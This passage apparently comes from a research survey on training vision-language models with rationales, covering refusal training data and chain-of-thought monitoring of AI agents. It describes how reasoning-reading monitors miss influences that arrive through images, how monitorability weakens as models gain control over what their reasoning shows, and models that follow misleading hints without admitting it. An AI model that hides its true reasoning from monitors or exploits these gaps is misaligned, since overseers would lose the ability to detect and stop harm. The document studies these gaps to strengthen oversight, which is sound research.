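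None of these studies compares students trained on rationales the teacher wrote with the answer in hand against students trained on rationales written without it. Such a test would need one teacher to write both sets for the same questions, and a third student trained on short answers. Researchers could then plant hints and measure whether the students differ in how often they follow a hint and how often they admit it. For now, a good argument and examples of teachers' behaviour support the claim that supplying answers teaches students to justify an answer rather than work it out, but the effect on students has not been measured.

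### Reasons to refuse or help

Developers can also use rationales to teach a model when to refuse a request. Each record contains an image, a request, reasons why helping would or wouldn't cause harm, and then either help or a refusal. The right response can depend on the image. For example, "How do I open this?" is an ordinary question about a jam jar, but it could be a request for help with theft if the image shows the lock on a stranger's bicycle.

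A useful test has to measure both how often the model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, since a model that refuses everything never helps with a harmful request but is useless. The experiments with hints and edited images did not measure either error. Isolating the effect of the reasons would also require comparison with a matched student trained without them.

An answer-match filter is weak protection for this kind of data because the answer has essentially two possible values, so faulty reasoning can easily reach the right one. For example, a rationale might support the correct refusal to help with the bicycle by misidentifying the lock as a weapon. A student model trained on it would learn the right decision for a reason that makes it refuse harmless requests elsewhere.

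The hint experiments suggest that evaluators also need to judge a model's reply separately from the reasoning that precedes it. A model that can name a misleading hint and still follow it might also describe a request as dangerous and then help with it.

### Visible reasoning as a means of oversight

Written reasoning also interests people who supervise AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers increasingly use AI systems as agents that carry out long tasks on their own. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a common safeguard is to have a second AI model review the agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent uses to plan them, with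 the aim of stopping the agent before it causes harm.

Reasoning text can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, which a record of actions can't do. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) consider monitoring this text a valuable opportunity but warn that it is imperfect and may be fragile. Some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, so they recommend combining monitoring with other safety methods.

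The polygon experiment gives a rough idea of how much a monitor could miss. A monitor that flagged every mention of a hint in the reasoning would catch 43 of the 49 wrong answers (88%) when both kinds of hint were present, but only 4 of 44 (9%) when the only hints were marks on the image. A monitor that reads only the text is therefore bad at detecting influences that come through the image. Similarly, if a model misreads a button on a screen, its plan may look harmless to a monitor that can't see the screen. Rationales that point to image regions would make such mistakes easier to check if the monitor also receives the image.

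Visible reasoning may become less useful as models improve. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in their institute's tests of new models, some faster than expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links part of this to training. Models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows.

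The last finding could matter for most large multimodal rationale datasets, because they are model-generated. But OpenAI's result is about model-generated data in general, and fine-tuning a small vision-language model on rationales could have a different effect. A related concern is whether a monitor could still detect a problem from compressed rationales. The DRT experiments didn't test this. They measured how shorter reasoning affected accuracy and token use.

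Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an additional training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They tested it on three language models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because of compression, and monitorability improved in all three. In models without this problem, it also helped monitors predict unsafe responses. The reward requires no labels, and because it doesn't involve a monitor, it avoids teaching the model to fool a particular one. For questions about images, however, a rationale can predict the answer perfectly while both are wrong about the picture, so this reward would not replace a check against the image.
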